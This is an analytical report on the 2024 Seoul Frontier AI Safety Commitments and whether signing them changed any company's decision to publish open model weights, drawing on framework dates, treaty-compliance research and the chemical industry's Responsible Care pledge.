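# Did signing the Seoul AI safety commitments change any decision to release model weights?

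## What the companies promised in Seoul in May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about the severe risks of their most advanced models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had agreed to them by then, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it assesses severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised not to deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point.

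Some of these companies only sell access to models that stay on their own servers, while others publish models as files that anyone can download and run. A promise not to deploy ought to matter most for the published files, because a company that later finds one dangerous cannot take it back.

### Open weights

A language model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this is less open than open source in the usual sense, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, and some attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. There are several levels of access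 between fully closed and fully open models, such as a chat application or an interface that lets other programs send the model requests.

When someone uses a closed model, the request goes to the company's server. The company can filter both the request and the model's answer, keep a log, and close the account of a customer who keeps asking for help with malware. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so a person who downloads the weights runs them without the safeguards, on their own hardware and with software they choose. Developers sometimes publish a filter alongside the model, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, users can trivially disable it.

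The only safeguards that travel with released weights are those trained into them, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can remove that tendency by training the model a little further, which developers call fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat current methods of making a model resist such tampering. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, and the signatory Zhipu (now Z.AI) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) that one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy for everybody else, so misusers don't need the skill to do it themselves.

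The most durable protection so far is for developers to remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Institute, working with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, found this more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. Tse and colleagues note that such a model can still use hazardous material if somebody supplies it, for instance through a search tool.

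A company also cannot recall model weights once it has published them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep it or host it elsewhere. A company can fix a flaw in a closed model for all users at once, but with an open-weight model it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

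Publishing weights still has benefits. Researchers can study the model directly, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and developers without the money to train a large model can adapt one to a language that the big companies neglect. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Closed models are not automatically safe either, since users find ways around their filters too, but the company can respond when that happens.

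### The text of the commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their models throughout development and before deployment, considering the context of deployment, how well their safeguards work, and "foreseeable use and misuse". If a model's weights are open, it is highly foreseeable that someone will remove its safeguards. A company that tested a model only with its safeguards intact before publishing it would struggle to reconcile that with paragraph I, although the paragraph does not explicitly require testing with the safeguards removed.

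Under Paragraph II, each company is to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and check whether a model has reached them. Companies can define thresholds by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. A company should take outside advice on its thresholds, give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk, and keep the thresholds in line with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

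In paragraph III the companies promise to explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds. They give two examples of mitigations, modifying how the system behaves and "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Neither does much once a company publishes a model's weights, because the security controls no longer serve a purpose and fine-tuning can reverse many of the changes in behaviour.

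Paragraph IV contains the central promise. The companies agree to set out processes to develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after mitigations, would stay below their thresholds. In extreme cases, where mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The commitments could lead a company to sell access to a model but withhold its weights. Suppose, for example, that a company's threshold is real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon, and its tests show that a new model gives such help once someone switches off its safeguards. On the company's own servers, filters and account checks might bring the residual risk below the threshold, so the company could sell access. A downloaded copy has no filters, and someone can train away its refusals,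 so the residual risk of publishing the weights is close to the risk with no mitigation. Under paragraph IV the company should then withhold the weights, though it need not abandon the model. For a developer of open-weight models, paragraph IV's ordinary requirement to keep residual risk below the threshold therefore matters more than its provision about stopping altogether.

In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself. It should still share what it withholds from the public with trusted actors, including its home government, as appropriate. A signatory could therefore cancel a release because a model had crossed the company's threshold, tell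 its government, and publish nothing, without plainly breaking its commitments.

The remaining paragraphs have less to do with release. The companies promised to keep investing in risk assessment (V), assign internal responsibilities and resources (VI), and explain how outsiders take part in judging the risks of their models (VIII).

### What the text leaves open

The commitments contain no clause on publishing weights. They mention weights twice, in the preamble and in paragraph III, and both mentions concern protecting "unreleased" weights from theft. The drafters evidently knew that companies release some weights, since they specified "unreleased", but they did not address the released ones. No shared rule has emerged since. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of how governments and developers treat open-weight models, reports large differences in safety practice and no commonly adopted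 standards.

A second gap is that each company sets its own risk threshold. Companies should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but nobody has to approve the thresholds, and Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition. Governments were meant to work on shared thresholds in a separate effort. Even a lenient threshold can satisfy paragraph II if the company explains its choice and meets the paragraph's other conditions. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for a model that anyone can download than for one on a server, because more people can misuse a downloadable model and its developer cannot intervene. The Seoul text does not require companies to make that adjustment.

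A company can also base its threshold on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues treat this as one serious approach to open-weight models, but they warn that small additions can accumulate over many releases into a large increase that would not be visible in any single release. Each publisher could truthfully say that its model added little to the risk from earlier ones.

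The scope of the promise may be its weakest part. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a strict reading, this excludes models that trail the leaders, as open-weight models usually do. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute later measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A company could therefore publish a model more capable than any that existed in May 2024 and argue that the commitments didn't cover it because rivals had better ones.

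That reading seems too clever. The definition does not specify how closely a model must match the leaders, or on which tasks, and a model can trail them in general while equalling them at something dangerous. Tse and colleagues more sensibly apply their own framework to models that "approach or match" the frontier in the areas that matter for risk. Still, the Seoul wording leaves the loophole open to any signatory that wants to use it.

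Nobody enforces the commitments, which are explicitly voluntary and provide for no inspector or penalty. Paragraph IV relies on each company's own assessment. The preamble also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve" if the companies explain the change in a public update, so a signatory may move a threshold it finds inconvenient. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release announcing them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

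### Whether publishing weights counts as deployment

The companies promised not to *deploy* a model above their thresholds, but the text doesn't define the word. A determined lawyer could argue that the promise doesn't cover releasing weights. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines deployment as putting a system into operational use, and model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study or modify. By those definitions, a company that uploads a model's weights is releasing the model, which is deployed only by whoever runs it.

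The distinction is weak. The same glossary entry describes deployment as making a system available to users in real-world settings, which a public download does. The UK AI Security Institute writes of a "continuum of deployment options" from fully closed to fully open. Tse and colleagues, who include a signatory, also list controlled downloads among a developer's deployment options. Both works came out after the summit, so they are evidence of how people in the field use the word but cannot prove what the drafters intended.

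The day after the signing, the UK government issued *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In it, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described the companies' task as setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". Her summary does not bind the companies, but it shows how the UK, which brokered the text and was one of the two host governments, understood the commitments.

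The narrow reading would also have the odd result of binding a company that offers a model through a website it can shut down, while exempting one that releases the weights and cannot take them back. Meta's statement in the announcement celebrated the open release of Llama 3, yet under this reading its promise would barely have covered its main way of distributing models. The Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi said on the same occasion that it was committed to open-sourcing its language models. The commitments do not forbid open weights, and neither organization can have thought they did. On the natural reading, publishing weights is a form of deployment, permitted below a company's threshold and ruled out above it.

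### The signatories and their deadline

The table lists the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 and the four that joined later. The last column names a family of language models whose weights the company has published, whether before or after signing. A dash means the company has no well-known family of this kind.

| Company | Signed | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2024 | – |
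| Anthropic | May 2024 | – |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Command R |
| Google | May 2024 | Gemma |
| G42 | May 2024 | Jais |
| IBM | May 2024 | Granite |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | – |
| Meta | May 2024 | Llama |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Phi |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | Mistral, Mixtral |
| Naver | May 2024 | HyperCLOVA X SEED |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | GPT-2, gpt-oss |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | – |
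| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | Falcon |
| xAI | May 2024 | Grok-1 |
| Zhipu | May 2024 | GLM |
| 01.AI | by February 2025 | Yi |
| Magic | by February 2025 | – |
| MiniMax | by February 2025 | MiniMax-01 |
| NVIDIA | by February 2025 | Nemotron |

Fifteen of the twenty signatories have published weights of some kind, but open release matters more to some than to others. Open models were a large part of the business for Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Google and OpenAI publish the weights of smaller models and keep their strongest ones on their own servers, so their decisions about releasing weights affect only a minor part of their business.

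The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. The four companies that joined late appeared on the UK government's list only on 7 February, three days before the summit, according to MLex (2025), a news service on regulation. After the deadline had passed, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still showed seven signatories without a framework.

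## What would show that a signature changed a release

A signatory that keeps a dangerous model's weights private has kept its promise, but it might have kept them private anyway. The effect of signing is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done had it not signed (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because each company either signed or didn't. Researchers who study treaties face the same problem. States generally comply with the treaties they sign, but von Stein (2005) points out in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that they may comply because of the treaty or because of whatever led them to sign it.

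Signing changed a release if the company would have acted differently had it not signed. It might have published weights that it instead withheld, or published them earlier. It might also have published a different version of the model, such as one trained on unfiltered data.

### From the signature to the release

The most direct route from a signature to a changed release has four links:

1. The signature led the company to adopt a threshold that it would not otherwise have had.
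2. The company tested a model against that threshold before it decided whether to publish the weights.
3. The model reached the threshold, or the company could not rule out that it had.
4. The company withheld, delayed or modified the release because of that result.

If any one of these fails, there was no effect by this route. Suppose a company's threshold stops a release, but the company wrote the threshold a year before the Seoul summit. The signature then had no effect, unless the company would have dropped the threshold had it not signed. Some thresholds may predate the summit, because the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI regulation.

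Before a company releases weights, it has to test the model with its refusals trained away. If the model still scores far below the threshold, the framework permits its release, so the company publishes it as it would have without a framework.

A signature could also influence a release decision without any test result, by giving a safety team a better argument in a meeting or making executives more nervous about bad publicity. Such effects would be much harder to trace because there would be no threshold or score to check. A broken link is therefore strong but not quite conclusive evidence against an effect.

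### Why an effect would be hard to see

Companies may sign only what they already intend to do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises, which US companies began making to the White House in 2023. They used thirty yes-or-no indicators, based on what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged about 45%. Both groups had had more than fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices fitted the promises better. The scores measure whether a company has disclosed conduct that matches its promises, not whether the promises caused that conduct. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments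 ask signatories to report what they changed compared with what they would have done anyway. The Seoul signatories promised transparency, but they did not promise to report this comparison.

Companies don't normally announce that they trained a model and then shelved it, and the Seoul commitments allow them to inform their governments without publishing anything. If the commitments did stop a release, that case would be among the least likely to appear in the public record, and a study of only released models would tend to miss it.

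A company may also act early to avoid reaching its threshold. Suppose it expects its next model to be dangerously good at biology, so it removes the relevant papers from the training data. The finished model scores below the threshold and the company publishes it on time. The threshold changed what the company released, even though no test result reached it. The published test report would look the same if the company had never thought about the threshold and its model happened to be weak at biology. Only the reasons for the filtering and the date of the decision would distinguish the two cases.

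A decision can also have several causes. Meta, for example, could have had commercial reasons as well as safety reasons to keep the weights of its Muse Spark model closed. A company may want to charge for access, keep its methods from competitors or avoid lawsuits. If one of those reasons was enough by itself, the company would have made the same decision without signing, even if the model did reach a threshold and everyone involved sincerely worried about it.

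Companies also have a motive to give safety as the reason for a commercial choice. A developer that has long praised openness will disappoint many users if it starts to charge for access, and citing the model's dangers is more flattering than saying it is too valuable to give away. Companies have some reason to avoid calling their own models dangerous, since doing so invites questions from regulators. Still, a public statement about safety is easy to make, and outsiders can rarely check it.

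### Evidence from weak to strong

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. The ranking assumes that each item concerns the same release and that nothing else is known.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A published framework | The company has a threshold | Whether anyone applied it |
| A statement citing safety | The company gives safety as its reason | Whether that was the real reason, and whether a threshold was involved |
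| A published test result at the threshold | The company tested the model and it reached the threshold | Whether the result changed the decision |
| A dated plan to release the weights, later dropped | The company changed its mind | Why it did so |
| Internal records or testimony | The reasons people gave at the time, or later under questioning | Whether the account is complete and honest |
| An audit | An outsider with access followed the case from threshold to decision | What the company would have done without signing, which remains a judgment |

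A framework ranks lowest as evidence because it describes an intention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75% for its protocol for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, while noting that the protocol needs more detail on who decides and when. The grade is for the protocol as written, so a company could earn it without ever having stopped a model.

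Developers also revise their frameworks, often without much notice. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Of the changes he traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of the changes that mattered, the developer's own account of the revision did not make clear which commitment had changed and in what direction, and in 30% it did not mention the change even in general terms. A language model did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgments, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Any release decision should be compared with the version in force that day, which may differ from the one now on the company's website.

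A dropped plan is stronger evidence than a test result because it provides a baseline. OpenAI's delay of its gpt-oss models, for instance, counts as a delay only if there was an earlier release date. The best public evidence would be a dated plan to publish the weights, followed by a test result at the threshold and then an announcement that the plan was off. If the company dropped the plan before it ran the test, the result cannot have been the reason.

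Internal records are better still, especially minutes or messages written before anybody expected outsiders to read them. Testimony is less reliable, because executives have reputations to protect and former employees may have grievances, but questioning can expose inconsistencies. A draft framework from before May 2024 that already contained the threshold would suggest that the Seoul commitments did not prompt the company to write it.

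Only an audit with access to the underlying documents could check the whole chain. Bengio and colleagues report that no standardised external audits exist and that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and little information is public. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the upper rows of the table.

### What would count against an effect

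The strongest evidence against an effect would be a company publishing the weights of a model that exceeded the company's own risk threshold, with no mitigation that still works after download. That would break the central promise and show that the signature did not constrain the release. Finding such a case requires a test result, which the company usually controls, so the absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

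A company could reach the same outcome more discreetly by raising its threshold shortly before the release. This isn't always bad faith, since a threshold can be badly drawn and the Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach. But if a company loosens a threshold just as a model is about to reach it, the threshold probably did little to constrain the company. Records showing that the company had settled on closed weights before it tested the model would also count against an effect from signing, as would evidence that similar companies that never signed made the same choice at the same time.

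If a model's test scores are low, releasing it complies with the commitments, and the company has no reason under them to withhold it. The release is therefore weak evidence that signing affected the company's decision, and it doesn't show what the company would do with a model that reached the threshold.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A signatory has kept a model's weights closed, and an observer wants to know whether signing made the difference. The observer gives each of the four links a two-in-three chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 20%.

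The company then announces that it kept the weights closed for safety. The observer assumes that a company would say so in 60% of cases where the signature had an effect, and in 30% of cases where it had none. Imagine 100 companies in this position. The signature had an effect on 20 of them, and 12 of those cite safety. It had no effect on the other 80, and 24 of those cite safety too. That makes 36 companies citing safety, of which 12 were affected by their signatures, so the chance of an effect has risen to 33%:

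(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%

The statement is some evidence that the signature changed the decision, but it is still twice as likely that the signature changed nothing. If the company had given no such reason, the chance that the signature changed the decision would have fallen to 8 in 64, or 12.5%.

Now suppose that companies cite safety 60% of the time whether or not the signature had an effect. The statement then comes from 12 of the 20 affected companies and 48 of the 80 unaffected ones. Among the companies that make it, the chance of an effect is 12 in 60, the same 20% that the observer started with, so the statement is no evidence of an effect.

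The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often it turns up when there was an effect than when there was none. If the observer starts from a 20% chance of an effect, the evidence has to turn up more than four times as often to make an effect more likely than not. Minutes that give the threshold as the reason for the decision might be strong enough. If the observer would expect to find such minutes in 20% of cases with an effect and 2% of cases without one, finding them would raise the chance from 20% to 71%. Repeating the public statement in ten interviews would add almost nothing, because a company that makes it once will usually make it again.

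### Comparing signatories with other companies

Economists often estimate the effect of a policy with a comparison called difference-in-differences. They measure how much a group changed after the policy, then subtract the change over the same period in a group that the policy did not cover:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (non-signatories after − non-signatories before)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that signatories withheld the weights of 30% of their new models before Seoul and 50% afterwards, while other companies went from 10% to 20%. The signatories' figure rose by 20 percentage points and the others' by 10, so the estimated effect of signing is 10 points. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if both would have changed by the same amount without the promise.

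There are too few companies for this to work well. Only fifteen signatories have published weights of any kind, so one company changing its policy moves the share by almost seven points. Counting models instead of companies doesn't help much, because one strategic decision can cover a whole family of models. Since sixteen companies signed at the same time, anything else that affected them from mid-2024 onwards would look like an effect of signing. The percentages would also be guesswork, because nobody outside the companies knows how many models they withheld.

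The required assumption is doubtful because companies chose whether to sign. Those that did may have been more worried about safety than the rest, or may have had more to gain by selling access. Either would push them towards closed weights after 2024, even if they had not signed.

Spillover causes the opposite error. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never signed, might adopt some of the signatories' practices because customers or officials come to expect them. Both groups would then become more careful, so subtracting the non-signatories' change from the signatories' would understate the commitments' effect.

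### Treaties that screen

Political scientists have argued about self-selection with much better data. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, states promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein re-examined the same data, covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and found that much of the change came before the signature. The share of countries with restrictions began to fall sharply around four years before signing, from 70% to 31%. After she controlled for economic conditions, countries in those last four years behaved in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from countries that had already signed.

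She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Those who take it are sicker to begin with, so comparing their health with everyone else's doesn't show whether the drug works. The IMF usually urged members to remove their restrictions before signing Article VIII. She argues that the treaty mostly screened for countries that were going to comply anyway and did little to constrain them.

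To separate the two, von Stein estimated three linked equations: one for whether a country signs, one for whether a signatory restricts payments and one for whether a non-signatory does. The equations allow for causes that nobody can measure directly but that could influence both signing and later behaviour, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. After this correction, signatories were 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in their first year without restrictions, but the treaty made almost no difference after that.

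Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign because it means to comply, later want to break its word in a crisis, and hold back because it signed. Good behaviour before the signature may also be an effect of the treaty, if a government is preparing for a promise it expects to make. Von Stein had considered that explanation and thought it unlikely, partly because countries became more likely to restrict payments again after the year they signed, which one would not expect from governments protecting their reputations.

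In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins also criticize her statistics. When they removed her model's correction for self-selection, the estimate rose only from 13 points to about 16, so most of the gap between her result and the original 27 came from other modelling choices, mainly how each study handled time. They then matched between 42 and 47 signings with non-signatory countries that had similar economies and the same record of restrictions over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 points less likely to restrict payments (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

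The reply seems right that evidence of screening doesn't rule out constraint, but its new estimate is less decisive. Matching accounts only for measured differences, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. In one of their matched samples, about two-thirds of the signatories still had restrictions the year before signing, so the estimate applies mainly to countries that had not changed their behaviour in advance. Eight years later, Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, still saw significant limitations in the methods researchers had used on this problem. Some 3,100 yearly observations of countries could not settle whether signing constrains behaviour, so the release decisions of a few AI companies won't settle it either.

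The Seoul commitments may not even have screened out companies that didn't intend to comply. In von Stein's account, a treaty screens when joining is demanding enough to deter states that don't mean to comply. The IMF preferred members to make the difficult changes before they signed. The AI companies could sign first and write their frameworks later, and eight of the twenty had still not published one by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A signature in May 2024 was therefore weak evidence even of a company's intentions.

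### The chemical industry's pledge

A pledge by companies is a closer parallel than a treaty. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, when public trust in the industry had collapsed after several disasters, above all the Union Carbide accident in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Members accepted six codes with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution and worker safety. As in Seoul, each company set its own targets. Companies also assessed their own progress, with no outside verification required, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

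King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used the US government's register of toxic emissions to compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. The data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business.

The firms that joined were dirtier than their peers, so self-selection can also draw in companies with poor records, which have more need of a pledge's good name. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In some of the models they improved more slowly, but that difference was not significant after King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. The study is therefore better evidence that the pledge failed to help than that it did harm.

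King and Lenox also compared members and non-members before and after the programme began, in effect a difference-in-differences test. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members improved at about the same pace as before. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period. Members could have cited that fall as proof that their pledge worked, and only the comparison with other firms shows how weak that evidence would have been.

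King and Lenox suggest a more favourable explanation for the same result. The programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it and pushed them to improve. If so, the pledge had an effect, but the comparison counted that effect against it. Lenox attributed the industry's long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

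King and Lenox suggest in their conclusion that a pledge like this may need penalties, imposed by outsiders who can find out what each company is doing. Even their limited findings depended on a US law that required plants to report their emissions every year, whether or not the owner had joined the programme. AI companies file no comparable public reports on the models they trained, tested and decided not to publish.

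## Whether signing led companies to publish thresholds

For signing to change a release, it would first have to lead the company to adopt a threshold it would not otherwise have had. The dates of companies' safety frameworks are the obvious evidence to check. Three companies had a framework before the Seoul summit, and nine more published their first one afterwards.

### When the frameworks appeared

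| Company | First published framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | 2024, before the summit |
| Naver | 2024, after the summit |
| Meta | February 2025 |
| Amazon | February 2025 |
| Cohere | February 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft |
| G42 | by March 2025 |
| Magic | by March 2025 |
| Microsoft | by March 2025 |
| NVIDIA | by March 2025 |

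METR's *Published company policies* gives the date for Anthropic, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* gives the years for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bengio and colleagues date Naver's framework to 2024. Most of the later dates come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which links to each framework. Cohere's file has February 2025 in its name, and the xAI draft that METR links to is dated 20 February. Amazon's file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9". If "2-9" is the date of the last edit, Amazon finished its framework on 9 February, the day before the deadline, which was the opening of the Paris summit.

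The clustering of publications in February 2025 is good evidence that signing led companies to publish frameworks. METR's comparison of August 2024 covered three frameworks, and its comparison of March 2025 covered twelve. The Seoul commitments gave companies a particular reason to publish in February 2025 rather than the previous autumn, which a general trend toward publishing frameworks would not have done.

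New rules don't explain the date well either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for frameworks, came out in July 2025. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires them, became law that September. Companies may have expected these rules, but that would not have made them rush to finish by 10 February.

All twelve companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, and METR listed no framework from a company outside them in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade the largest developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two leading Chinese developers that never signed, still had no framework in June 2026. Companies willing to write a framework are more likely to promise one, which could explain part of this difference but not why so many of them finished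 in the same month.

Two cases are less clear, though neither changes the overall conclusion much. Magic joined the commitments late, so it may have written its policy before it signed. Google DeepMind published its first framework less than five months before the summit. It could have been preparing for a promise it expected to make, as Simmons and Hopkins suggested some governments do before signing a treaty.

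Signing probably led several companies to publish a framework that they would otherwise have published later or not at all. The largest American developers might have published one later anyway, because Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. Without signing, a company such as Meta might have published its framework about eleven months later than it did.

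The dates show that companies met a deadline when doing so took only some staff time and legal review, but they don't show whether the commitments affected releases. Companies might behave quite differently when the same promise requires them to give up a release, since withholding a finished model means losing users and sometimes revenue.

### The eight companies without a framework

By METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework for severe risks by December 2025. METR found no framework from 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. IBM had summarized its existing practices for governing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither.

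Six of the eight companies publish open weights (all except Inflection AI and Samsung). None of these six published a threshold, so a published threshold cannot have stopped any of their releases. They might have had private thresholds, but the commitments asked for public ones, and outsiders cannot check private ones.

At least two of the eight still had no published framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and listed Mistral and Zhipu as signatories whose framework "is not published". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, presented at a conference that month, reports no framework from Zhipu or the other two Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, but it relies partly on METR's December list. The institute's index does not cover IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung or the Technology Innovation Institute, so METR's list is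 still the better source for those four, though any of them could have published a framework since.

Mistral may have an unpublished framework. It has signed the EU's code of practice, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. If Mistral has done so, it was more because of European law than because of its Seoul commitment, whose deadline it had already missed.

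The trackers have disagreed about whether Zhipu published a framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited it with publishing one and said implementation was in progress. METR's list did not include one a month later, and by July 2026 the institute itself recorded that Zhipu had not published one.

Most likely, Zhipu described itself this way. In a survey that year, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked signatories to pick the description that best fitted their framework, and one option, "Published & Implementation in progress", nearly matches the wording of the November entry. Zhipu may have had another document in mind or been optimistic about its progress. METR's method is more reliable on this narrow point because METR links to the documents it counts, so readers can check them.

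### What the frameworks promise

Some published frameworks contain no thresholds. In its December 2025 edition, METR found capability thresholds, meaning descriptions of what a model would have to be able to do before the company considered the risk severe, in nine of the twelve frameworks. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had none. METR also found conditions for halting a deployment in every framework except those of Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA.

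Microsoft's framework sets fairly specific thresholds. It rates a model's risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as high if the model gives a moderately skilled person, such as someone with a science degree, meaningful help in developing and delivering a known threat. The rating is critical if the model significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. Testers can use these definitions, but someone still has to decide how much help is "meaningful".

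SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored the wording of the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. These criteria are severe for such a young field, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural.

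SaferAI's finding about discretion matters more here than its scores. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and often it isn't clear who makes the final decision. SaferAI concludes that outsiders can hardly predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that promises to consider a pause "as appropriate" keeps that promise whether or not it pauses. Outsiders therefore have little basis for tracing any particular release decision to a framework written this way.

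Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Several measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, which SaferAI warns could lower standards across the industry.

SaferAI had a stake in the result for G42. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder and a co-author of the study, said in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), that SaferAI had co-written G42's framework, one of the twelve.

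The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that monitors technology companies, also gave low grades in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, published nine days after the deadline. It judged that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise, and it gave six of those ten an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published something, because the Midas Project assessed the content of the policies as well as their existence. It found the thresholds vague at every company.

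For the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F. Mistral, which signed but has no framework, got the same F as DeepSeek, which never signed. Zhipu, another signatory, got the same D- as Alibaba Cloud, a non-signatory. These are too few companies for a proper comparison, but the graders evidently gave little credit for signing without publishing a framework. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has to assume official reports are truthful.

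### Frameworks and the publication of weights

METR compares nine elements common to these frameworks. Only one mentions model weights, and it concerns protecting them from theft, not whether a company may publish them. Eleven of the twelve frameworks, all but Naver's, include such security measures.

A general rule against deploying a dangerous model would also cover releasing its weights, if publishing weights counts as deployment. The table shows which parts of such a rule METR found in six frameworks published after the summit.

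| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| Cohere | No | No | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code |
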